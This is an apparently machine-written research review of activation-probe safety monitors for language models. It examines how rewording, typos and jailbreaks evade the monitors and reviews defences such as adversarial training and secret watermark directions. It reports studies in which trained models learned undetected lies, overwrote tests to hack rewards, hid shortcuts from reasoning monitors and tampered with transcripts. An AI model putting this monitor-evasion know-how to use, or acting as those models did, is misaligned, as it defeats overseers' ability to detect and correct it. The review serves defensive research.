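The dispute depends on how the scores of several peaks change together across versions of the same text, which researchers can measure. They could take a harmful text with several peaks, reword it a few hundred ways without changing its meaning, and record which peaks fall below a chosen level in each version. They would have to match peaks by passage rather than by token number, because rewording changes the positions of tokens.

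*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) offers a model for this kind of comparison. It kept each probe and its test texts fixed, changed only the numerical precision or the batch size, and compared the verdicts text by text. Overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The study also tested whether larger batches pushed activations steadily in one direction. If they did, the distance between the results for batches of 4 and 16 would equal the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. Instead, at lower precision, the three distances were about equal in all 224 comparisons, as expected if each setting added its own random error.

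Rewording a text changes much more than rounding does, so rewording could still make peaks fall together. Suppose each of five peaks falls in half of 200 reworded versions. All five would fall together in about 6 versions if they fell independently, and in about 25 if they had a correlation of 0.2 in the shared-fate model. That difference is large enough to detect.

Researchers should also count how often all the peaks fall together, because correlations between pairs don't determine this. Suppose each score's change is the sum of a random part shared by all the peaks and a random part of its own, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. A peak falls when its sum is negative, so all $n$ peaks fall when the shared part, with its sign reversed, is larger than every individual part. Each of these $n+1$ values is equally likely to be the largest, so this happens with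 probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 17% for five peaks and 5% for 20. The correlation between any two falls is one third. The shared-fate model with the same pairwise correlation gives 19% for five peaks but still 17% for 20.

A miss rate for whole texts doesn't show whether the peaks fall below the threshold independently or together. Suppose a monitor that uses the maximum score misses half of the altered versions of a text with five peaks. Each peak might fall independently 87% of the time, or all five might fall together 50% of the time. If they fall independently, a probe that found 20 such peaks would miss only about 6% of the versions. If they fall together, it would still miss half, and the operator would need a monitor that reads something else.

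## Whether altered inputs lower the scores, and what repairs the probe

Researchers have rarely tracked individual peaks from one version of a text to the next. Several have measured how often a monitor's classification changes when a text is altered, with alterations ranging from accidental rounding differences to rewording meant to hide a request. A monitor that selects among many tokens is fairly robust to the accidental changes. Rewording causes far more misses, and a peak-based rule gives only limited protection against it.

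### Rounding differences

A model can compute slightly different activations for the same text each time it runs. Computers round after each step of a long sum, so the result depends on the order of the steps. That order can change with the batch size (the number of texts processed together), which varies with how busy a service is.

Khatri tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using probes that read a single token to judge film reviews or recognise spam. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed between two runs. At 32-bit precision, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

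These probes did not combine scores from many tokens, but a simple inequality suggests that peak-based monitors are no more exposed. If rounding turns each token score $s_t$ into $s'_t$, then

$$\left|\max_t s'_t - \max_t s_t\right| \le \max_t \left|s'_t - s_t\right|$$

The maximum can't change by more than the largest change in any token's score. The same limit applies to the mean, the highest window mean and the exponential moving average. MultiMax adds up several maxima, so its limit is the sum of its heads' limits. Rounding can therefore change a verdict only if the text's score was already very close to the threshold.

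Monitors that read the model's own response face a larger effect, because rounding can make the model choose a different next word. With a common 16-bit number format, two runs with different batch sizes were on different tokens by the twentieth generated token in 25% of cases. Across all of Khatri's comparisons, 12.9% of verdicts at that position changed when the generated tokens differed, but only 0.15% changed when the tokens matched at every position checked. The changes were almost evenly split between the two directions (6,671 and 6,813), so the probes did not become more lenient.

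An operator who reruns a flagged prompt may thus get a different response and a different verdict. Khatri suggests processing the generated text again in a fixed configuration, or using software whose results don't depend on the batch size. Both tasks were easier than safety monitoring, where harmful and harmless texts tend to lie closer together and operators set strict thresholds, so verdicts would probably change more often there.

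### Typing errors

Typing errors change the text but usually not its meaning. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi introduced single typing errors into 100 prompts and compared the activations of three models before and after. At the altered token, the activation changed direction by 43–56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. For scale, the final activations of two different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B were typically about 35° apart. The disturbance faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

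The angle limits how far a linear probe's score can move. If an activation of length $R$ turns by an angle $\theta$, the score changes by at most

$$|\Delta s| \le \lVert w \rVert \cdot 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

A turn of 50° can change the score by at most about $0.85\,\lVert w \rVert R$. Ten tokens after an error, the team measured a turn of 4.7° in Llama, which can change the score by at most $0.08\,\lVert w \rVert R$, about a tenth as much. The actual change is usually well below this limit, because only the part of the turn along $w$ affects the score.

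The team then tested Llama-3.1-8B probes that distinguish ordinary requests from malicious ones, including harmful requests and instructions hidden in other text. The training and test data came from 29 public datasets containing 168,440 texts. The first test added about three small errors near the end of each message. The second spread errors through the whole message as a stress test, not to imitate normal typing. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell at a false-positive rate of 1%.

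| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, averaged over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

When the errors were near the end of the text, the last-token probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious texts. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, which again obscures most of the damage. Adjusting the threshold would not fix this, because the 12-point loss remains when the false-positive rate on altered texts is also 1%.

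The median malicious text's score did not change, but about one in twenty lost at least 0.49, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network that read the same token did not help, as the network still lost 12.5 points. The weakness therefore came from reading a single position close to the errors. This also explains why the last-token probe lost less when there were many more errors, since fewer of them were right next to the token it read.

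The aggregation rules differ more clearly when errors occur throughout the text. The averaging network lost 16.8 points, which suggests that the errors pushed many token scores in a similar direction, since random changes would mostly have cancelled out in the average. Attention and MultiMax can rely on whichever suspicious tokens remain, while a plain average includes all the disturbed ones.

This result supports selective weighting in general, not the maximum specifically. The losses for attention and MultiMax differ by 0.13 points, but each varied by more than a point between test splits. Some of the loss may also come from real changes in how the models understood the text. A language model that compared responses before and after the errors were added judged that the intent was preserved in 94.6% of pairs, but in as few as 84% for some groups with errors throughout.

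These errors affected ordinary words and punctuation regardless of their importance. A peak-based monitor is more vulnerable to changes in the few words that produce its highest scores. *Latent Undertow* cites earlier work in which such targeted changes lowered probe accuracy from about 95% to about 80% on four open models.

### Known jailbreaks and reworded requests

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on two kinds of deliberately altered requests, neither of which appeared in the probes' training data. The first were harmful cyber requests altered with publicly known jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The second were requests that a language model had reworded.

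A monitor would be right to let a reworded request through if it were no longer harmful. An automatic grader therefore compared the model's response to the reworded request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. A rewording counted as a successful evasion only if the monitor missed it and the response was at least as harmful as that answer.

The table gives miss rates for the original and altered requests, and false-positive rates for two kinds of harmless security text.

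| Monitor | Original requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Reworded requests missed | Legitimate security questions flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 10.07% | 3.28% |
| Attention within ten-token windows (selected) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
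| Same design, maximum per head | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% | 11.48% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 5.17% | 44.78% | 4.70% | 3.28% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 16.78% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% | 19.67% |

The mean probe missed 70.48% of known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2.41%. Many of these jailbreaks add text around the original request without changing it. The added text probably dilutes the average, as the surrounding code did in the long prompts. A probe with attention over the whole text did as well as the selected probe, so a probe can learn to ignore added text without using a maximum or a window.

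The selected probe missed fewer jailbreaks than original requests. Perhaps the text added to get past the model's refusals looked suspicious itself, which made the request easier for the probe to recognise. The probe could lose this advantage against a new method whose added text looks ordinary.

Rewording the requests raised both probes' miss rates by 33.9 points, to 47.56% for the mean probe and 42.46% for the selected probe, which reads the highest-scoring tokens. The selected probe kept its small initial lead, but reading those tokens gave no extra protection against rewording.

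Adding text around the words that produce a peak doesn't remove it, but rewording replaces those words. If the new wording scores lower everywhere, no aggregation rule can recover the peak. The published results don't include token scores, so readers can't tell whether the peaks fell, moved to other tokens or spread over a longer passage.

Some peak-based rules caught many more of the reworded requests. The moving average missed only 14.15% of them, although it starts from the same kind of trained probe as the mean and flagged a similar share of ordinary short texts, about 1%. But it flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The lowest miss rate, 3.94%, came from an attention probe scored with the MultiMax rule, which flagged 70.49% of those conversations and 43.97% of harmless long texts. A reworded request may be longer than the original, and length alone tends to raise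 the highest score.

Peak-based rules did better in the fourth row of the table. Scoring the selected design by each head's maximum instead of by windows cut the miss rate on reworded requests from 42.46% to 22.97%, close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some reworded requests therefore still had tokens that stood out, and averaging within a ten-token window hid them. The false-positive rate stayed the same for multi-turn conversations but nearly doubled for legitimate security questions.

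The threshold matters about as much as the rule. Kramár and colleagues used stricter thresholds in the second set of results, where the selected probe missed 69.61% of reworded requests. Many of the requests it had caught before must have scored only a little above the old threshold. The attention probe missed 47.56%, with fewer false alarms on ordinary short texts (0.08% against 0.21%) but slightly more on legitimate security questions. At strict thresholds, weighing the whole text therefore caught more reworded requests than looking for one suspicious window.

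Other probes can do little better than chance when the wording changes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an honesty direction using activations for a set of questions, then tested it on paraphrases of those questions. In all five models tested, the AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on the paraphrases. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as restructuring the sentences or translating them into another language and back. The direction had mostly captured the phrasing of the questions, and testing only on the original wording would not have revealed this.

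The Gemini probes kept much more of their accuracy, possibly because their training data was more varied. Even so, testing a monitor on texts written in the same style as its training data reveals little about how it handles rewording. To measure this, an operator has to test it on reworded texts, at the threshold the monitor will use.

### Training on altered inputs

The most direct repair is to train the probe on altered texts. David, Fomin and LeVi randomly added one to four kinds of typing error near the end of each training text, kept its label, and extracted the activations again. The probe was still linear and still read the last token. They then tested it on the fixed combination of errors that had caused the 12-point loss.

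Training the probe on texts with errors raised detection on the altered texts from 85.4% to 93.84%, while detection on unaltered texts stayed at about 97.5%. The remaining loss was 3.7 points, so training removed about 70% of the original loss. But some weakness remained even for errors that the probe had seen in training. When texts contained only one kind of error, detection ranged from 93.84% to 97.98%, and the worst kind lowered detection as much as all the kinds combined.

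A simplified case shows why training covers only the changes it anticipates. Suppose that one kind of error always shifts activations along the direction $u$, a vector of length 1. A linear probe can become immune to it by removing the part of its weights that lies along $u$:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot u)\,u$$

The new weights give $w' \cdot u = 0$, so this error no longer affects the score. An alteration along a different direction $v$ changes the score by

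$$w' \cdot v = w \cdot v - (w \cdot u)(u \cdot v)$$

If $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, the second term is zero and the probe's sensitivity to $v$ doesn't change. Training on typing errors might therefore not make the probe any more robust to paraphrases, and training on current jailbreaks might not make it any more robust to future ones.

Immunity can also reduce detection. If harmful activations differ from harmless ones by the vector $m$ on average, the gap between their average scores changes from $w \cdot m$ to

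$$w' \cdot m = w \cdot m - (w \cdot u)(u \cdot m)$$

When the error shifts activations partly along the direction that separates harmful from harmless texts, making the probe less sensitive to the shift also makes it less sensitive to the difference between the texts. This tradeoff may explain why the probe stayed vulnerable to errors included in its training data.

Probes also perform worse on unfamiliar data that has not been altered. When the team trained each probe on 28 of the 29 datasets and tested it on the one left out, the average AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. For the last-token probe, detection at a false-positive rate of 1% averaged 38.9% on the seven left-out datasets that contained both kinds of text. The 12 points lost to typing errors look modest compared with that drop, and adding more kinds of error to the training data would not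 prevent the larger loss on unfamiliar data.

The Gemini results don't show how much training on reworded requests would have helped, because Kramár and colleagues kept such requests for testing. Such training might help a good deal if the rewordings share features, as texts by the same language model often do. But the probe could then learn to recognise that model's style instead of the harmful request, so a fair test would need harmless requests reworded in the same way and rewordings by a different model.

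### Reading a few tokens later

The other repair is to have the probe read a later token instead of changing the training texts. A typing error mainly affects nearby tokens, so a probe that reads further on is less affected. David, Fomin and LeVi added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activation at the end of that passage.

The added passage does not have to affect the model's answer. A language model's key-value cache holds intermediate results for the tokens already processed. The system saves this cache at the end of the user's message, processes the added passage, and takes the probe's reading. It then restores the saved cache, and the model writes its response without the passage in its context.

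The team trained a new probe for this position, using the same design and training texts as the old one. The table compares the new probe with the two earlier ones on errors near the end of the message, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Last-position probe | Detected, unaltered | Detected, with errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on altered texts | 97.54% | 93.84% | 3.7 points |
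| Reads after an added passage | 99.26% | 98.65% | 0.6 points |

When the probe read activations at a later point, it did better on texts with errors than the original probe did on texts without them, even though its training data contained no errors. The method relies on disturbances fading with distance, so it should work for any small change near the end of a message.

Distance explains only part of the improvement. Placing the passage in a separate block reserved for system instructions, rather than at the end of the user's message, roughly halved the remaining shift in the activation, although the distance was the same. The passage is also identical every time, so the activation at its end varies less between messages. That may be why detection improved on unaltered texts too.

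Reading the probe at later tokens relies on the language model to aggregate information from earlier tokens through attention. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question that worked in the same way, but it directed the model towards a particular kind of harm, whereas the passage here was neutral.

Later reading adds little delay or memory use. With one request at a time, it added less than 4 milliseconds for messages of up to about 1,500 tokens. With 32 requests at once, it added 71 to 135 milliseconds. It also used an extra 3.75 megabytes of memory per request.

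The experiment behind the 0.6-point figure tested this repair on only one layer of one model, and only with errors near the end of the message. Errors throughout the text are a harder case, because the activation at the end of the passage then draws on many disturbed tokens. On the datasets left out of training, later reading raised detection on unaltered texts from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered it by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 without later reading. In both cases the probe lost about a tenth of its detections, so later reading made it no more resistant to errors on unfamiliar data.

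A monitor that already reads many tokens has little to gain from later reading. Attention and MultiMax lost only 0.5 points to the same errors even without an added passage. Later reading is most useful to an operator who wants to keep a simple last-token probe. It does not address rewording, which changes what the whole message contributes to the final activation. The probe also still needs a single activation to reflect one harmful sentence in a very long prompt, a dependence that peak-based rules were designed to avoid.

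### Adversarial training and newer defences

Training on altered inputs prepares a probe for changes that its designer chose in advance. Adversarial training instead looks for the changes that do the most damage to the current probe. In general form, it chooses the monitor's weights $w$ to solve

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell\big(y, S_w(x')\big)\right]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of allowed alterations of the text $x$, $S_w$ is the monitor's score, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the error. The inner step finds the alteration that produces the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the monitor to classify the altered text correctly. Training on random errors replaces that worst case with an average over a fixed list.

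In practice, developers alternate between the two steps, and each round repairs the weaknesses the last search found. Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that these rounds did not produce a monitor that withstood an adaptive attacker, although the conference version reports that some probe designs are more robust than others. The geometry of the simplified case suggests one reason. Removing a linear probe's sensitivity to one direction leaves it sensitive to others, and activations in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, have 4,096 dimensions.

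More recent defensive work accepts that attackers may be able to lower the score, but tries to ensure that they can do so only by making the harmful output worse. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) reports that attackers on small models could suppress a learned monitor only by giving up the harmful result, but that a defence trained against that monitor still failed when attacked again. This trade-off would also help a peak-based monitor if the activations that produce its peaks are necessary for carrying out the request.

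One way to create the trade-off is to train the language model while leaving the probe fixed. The forum post *training against the monitor* describes this method and examines it in two small Llama 3.2 models. Developers first train and freeze a probe, then repeatedly search for inputs that fool it and adjust the model until the probe again classifies the model's activations on those inputs as harmful. The post presents this as a way to make attacks take more effort and does not claim that it stops them all.

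In both models, training had produced components whose output was strongly aligned with the probe's direction. This alignment did not keep the scores high, because the input still determined how strongly those components responded. As pressure increased, the smaller model's components kept raising the score, but the rest of the model lowered it by far more. In the larger model, the components responded more weakly. At the highest pressure tested, the probes detected none of the 60 harmful cases for either model.

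That test was severe because the attacker had full access to the model and all its probes, which users of a hosted service don't have. It also used only one trained model of each size and no matching model without the special training. The result shows how this defence failed in two cases, but not how much effort it adds for an attacker in general.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes a monitor with a secret key. The method aligns the model's activations with a secret direction when the output violates a policy, and the monitor measures how far an activation lies along that direction. The method is intended for services whose base model is public but whose key is kept secret.

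Keeping an ordinary probe's weights secret gives less protection. Its direction depends on how the model already represents harm, so an outsider with the same model could train a similar probe on public data. With a secret direction chosen at random, the outsider's own probe would be a poor guide. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

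which is 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions. If activations varied equally in all directions, a change that lowered the score along a wrong guess by 10 points would typically move the score along the secret direction by only about 0.16. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the protection would be weaker than this. It would also end if the key or the specially trained model leaked, because anyone with that model could estimate the direction by comparing its activations for harmful and harmless texts.

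A secret direction addresses a different weakness from the aggregation rules. It makes it harder to find a change that lowers all the peaks together, but it doesn't reduce dilution in long texts. Also, if the model doesn't represent a reworded request as harmful, its activations may not align with the secret direction.

Claims about robustness also depend on what the probe is compared with. The workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* reported that activation monitors were more robust to adversarial pressure than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker had. A probe can be more robust than an external classifier and still fail against someone who targets it. In the Gemini tests, which monitor did better depended on how the inputs were altered. The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash but twice as many reworded requests, which is one reason to combine the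 two.

Most measurements of deployed or nearly deployed probes do not involve attackers who adapt to them. In its 2025 tests of monitors that use little compute, Anthropic ran its probes on Claude 3 Sonnet. The attacks had been written against Claude 3.5 models by people who did not know how the detection worked, and Anthropic cautions that the monitors' relative performance might differ under direct attack. Kramár and colleagues found that their own designs do little against adaptive attackers, and they cite an argument that significantly better protection is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

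## Whether training teaches a model to lower its own scores

Unlike altered inputs, training changes the model itself, including the activations used to score every token. A model's scores for harmful text might fall because developers fine-tune it for another purpose, because they penalise it for what a probe detects, or because the model lowers them without any penalty. Researchers have measured score changes in the first two cases. Evidence for the third is indirect and mostly concerns the text that models write.

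### Fine-tuning on ciphers

Shire and Kim found that ordinary model updates can move a probe's scores in either direction. He et al. tested a more adversarial kind of fine-tuning, which taught Llama-3.1-8B to work with text encoded in five character-level ciphers. They trained their probe only on the original model.

Before the fine-tuning, the model could not read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC on encoded text was about 60%. Afterwards, the same probe reached up to 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text. The fine-tuning that made encoded requests useful to an attacker therefore also helped the probe detect them. Even at 98.85%, a harmless text scores higher than a harmful one in 1.15% of pairs, more than eleven times as often as on plain text. AUROC also doesn't show whether the old threshold still works.

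Nothing in this fine-tuning rewarded low scores. An attacker who can fine-tune the model could train it both to answer encoded requests and to keep the probe's scores low, which would be a much harder test. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test attackers who optimise against the probe.

### A lie detector that labels the training data

A model that is penalised for triggering a probe may earn more reward by hiding the behaviour the probe targets than by dropping it. Whether training teaches the model to hide the behaviour or drop it depends partly on how much of the behaviour the probe catches.

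Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured this with about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. Their lie detector is a linear probe that reads only the last token, rather than relying on the highest-scoring tokens. They trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

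The labels deliberately favour successful lies, to imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless an alarm warns them. An undetected lie earns 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B with two methods. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces the better-scoring ones. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers, so the model doesn't explore. These are three of the resulting models:

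| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to more than 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, a lie scores $2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$ points on average, which beats the truth only if $p$ is below one third. At 57%, the average lie scores about 0.3 points, less than the truth would. The model that lied 93% of the time had evidently learned to tell lies that the detector misses. GRPO makes this easier to learn because it compares several attempts at the same question.

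The detector always read the original model's activations, so the trained model could not lower its scores by changing its own activations, only by wording its lies differently. Many of these lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

A limit on drift from the starting model also helped. GRPO maximises

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

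where $R$ is the reward and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the starting probabilities $\pi_0$. In the ideal solution, the odds of a hidden lie $h$ against an honest answer $a$ become

$$\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(a)} = \frac{\pi_0(h)}{\pi_0(a)}\; e^{(R_h - R_a)/\beta}$$

If the lie earns one point more, training multiplies its odds by about 7 at $\beta$ = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at $\beta$ = 0.1. Real training rescales rewards and stops short of this ideal, but the experiment showed the same tendency. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, training with $\beta$ below 0.05 produced about 90% undetected lies, and the share fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. $\beta$ mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90%. The limit works only if the starting model is honest, and Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest.

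### A peak-based probe as the penalty

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained against a peak-based monitor, a MultiMax probe with one head. Their main experiment gave programming problems to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model could overwrite the tests that check its program and collect the full reward without solving the problem. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called reward hacking. The probe had been trained on other kinds of data, and its threshold gave a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. Each experiment used ten random seeds.

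Even with the penalty, most runs ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one. The size of the rewards helps to explain this. A correct program earns 3 points, and code that compiles earns another 0.5. If the model solves a share $q$ of problems when it tries, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3q$ on average, while overwriting the tests earns 3.5. Suppose the monitor flags a share $d$ of cheating outputs and a share $f$ of honest ones, and each flag costs $P$ points. Cheating then earns less than honest work only if

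$$(d - f)\,P > 3(1 - q)$$

The model solved about 35% of problems when cheating took hold, so the right-hand side is 1.95. The table shows how far $d$ must exceed $f$, in percentage points, for three penalty sizes the team tested.

| Penalty per flag | Gap needed if the model solves 35% | Gap needed if it solves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | Impossible (130) | Impossible (100) |
| 3 points | More than 65 | More than 50 |
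| 6 points | More than 33 | More than 25 |

With the smallest penalty, cheating brings at least as much reward as honest work, even with a perfect monitor, and Wong and colleagues found that low penalties did not reduce cheating. With the standard penalty of 3 points and a false-positive rate of 5%, cheating brings more reward than honest work if the monitor catches less than 70% of it. Cheating has less of an advantage on easier problems because honest work brings more reward there. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones.

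The detection rate $d$ can fall during training. To test how much this matters, the team simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, whereas a real probe tends to miss the same kinds of output.

Wong and colleagues ran the trained model's outputs through the untrained model to find out why the probe missed them. If the probe misses an output in both models, the content itself escapes detection; a lower score in the trained model means that training changed the activations. The model first cheated in ways the probe already missed. Its activations shifted only after cheating had become common, lowering scores by 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. This probe's score depends on a single maximum, so the drop almost directly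 measures how far the peak fell. The team did not train against an averaging probe, so the result doesn't show whether peaks fall more easily than averages.

Larger penalties suppressed cheating better but also shifted the activations more. A penalty proportional to the probe's score rewards the model for every small decrease in that score. At 6 points, this penalty caused 40% of runs to end up producing only incorrect programs.

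Dropping flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them fully prevented the shift in activations. The model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe missed, because those outputs stayed in the training data and kept their reward. The team later used this method, with a lower threshold and easier problems, on medical questions where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Reward hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. On a task that rewarded biographies for containing many facts, the same method reduced invented facts only slightly. The probe for that task caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged while the model was being trained.

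A probe trained on cheating from earlier runs did better on the programming problems. When the team repeated those runs with the same random seeds, the model didn't cheat and its activations didn't shift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted down by 0.32. The probe was becoming less reliable, which a developer looking only at the model's behaviour would have missed.

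### How the score enters training

In Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading models' internals, separate two routes by which a penalty can lower a score. If $S$ is the monitor's score for an output $y$, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that the model writes $y$, then

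$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}\big[S\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta S\big]$$

The first term changes which outputs the model writes, and the second changes the score of an output without changing its text. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first, because it treats the score as a number and doesn't backpropagate through it. A developer who backpropagates through the probe also uses the second. For a linear probe, the gradient of a token score with respect to the activation is $w$, and this gives training the exact direction in which to move the activation.

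The aggregation rule determines which token scores training pushes down. With a maximum, each training step pushes down only the highest score, so five peaks would have to fall one after another. With a mean, each step pushes down all the scores equally but weakly. The difference may be smaller in practice, because all tokens share the model's weights and a change that lowers one peak can lower the others. Fel and colleagues note that the choice between a mean and a maximum affects how easily a model can evade the probe.

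In their experiments, the original probe stayed largely reliable when training used only the first term. Training through the score degraded the probe substantially, even in runs where reward hacking stopped. Wong and colleagues used only the first term in their penalty, but the activations still shifted. They write that this contradicts earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. The shift may have occurred because reinforcing low-scoring outputs also strengthens the internal states that came with them.

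Developers can rule out this shift by scoring the outputs with a frozen copy of the original model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a study of models that generate training tasks, takes this approach and explains that the trained model then can't improve its reward by moving the activations that the probe reads. The trained model can still exploit the probe's mistakes about the text itself, as Cundy and Gleave's model did.

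Another option is to keep updating the probe as the model changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) took models that complied with harmful requests and trained them using the gradient through the probe's score. With a frozen probe, the activations crossed the probe's boundary and the training error fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design.

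The best results came from combining 16 probes and treating a token as suspicious if any of them fired. This takes the maximum over probes rather than over tokens. The penalty applied to every token of a response, so the model could not avoid it by lowering only the highest token's score.

Responses sometimes became less harmful without becoming sensible refusals. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts, and many responses were broken text. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for delicious. The honesty experiment, by contrast, produced coherent answers.

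Libon and colleagues then trained new probes on the finished models. These reached AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, close to those on the original models. The finished models therefore still represented both in a form that a linear probe could read. But the test used labelled examples from existing datasets, so it doesn't show that a probe would catch every harmful response the models might write themselves.

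Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with a fixed probe on a frozen copy of the original model. At the same level of general ability, training with this probe reduced harmfulness more than training with the updated probes did, and the trained model remained easier to monitor. A fixed probe can thus be a good training signal when it reads a frozen model, even though it can be a poor one when it reads the model being trained, which can change its own activations.

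A new linear probe doesn't always help, because training may remove a concept from a layer or leave it in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose two numbers in an activation have the same sign in harmful texts and opposite signs in harmless ones, with each combination equally common. Both numbers then average zero in both kinds of text, so no weighted sum of them separates the two kinds on average. Their product separates the two kinds perfectly, because it is positive only in harmful texts. Fel and colleagues described an encoding of this kind and found that new linear probes recovered the concept in most but not all settings.

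Models trained specifically to evade probes have often succeeded, but *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) reports that an ensemble of different kinds of detectors kept an average accuracy of 89.8%, while baseline methods fell below 10%.

### What happens to written reasoning

Penalising a model's chain of thought can make it a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour in the same way. In one training run, Google developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

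Models may also become better at controlling their reasoning even when nobody penalises it. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Pachocki expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

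These findings concern text, and a model has no obvious way to identify which direction a probe measures. To lower its scores deliberately, it would have to carry out a harmful task while keeping its activations away from that direction. It might do this indirectly, by treating the task as a harmless exercise. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a conversation can change scores without any training, but they supplied the conversation themselves.

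### Whether to keep probes out of training

The main argument for keeping a probe out of training is that developers need a test the model has not trained on. If alarms become rare after training against one probe, a second probe kept out of training can help show whether the model has really improved. OpenAI describes a similar aim for its layered system, and its account has a section on monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion".

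Fitting a new probe after training only partly solves the problem, because it requires labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to collect when a program overwrites its tests. When deception leaves no visible sign, developers may need the old probe to find examples.

Evasion learned against one monitor can also carry over to monitors the model never trained against. When Wong and colleagues trained some models against an external classifier, its accuracy on the models' outputs fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other classifiers not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same outputs. These classifiers all judged text, so the result may not apply to an activation probe held in reserve.

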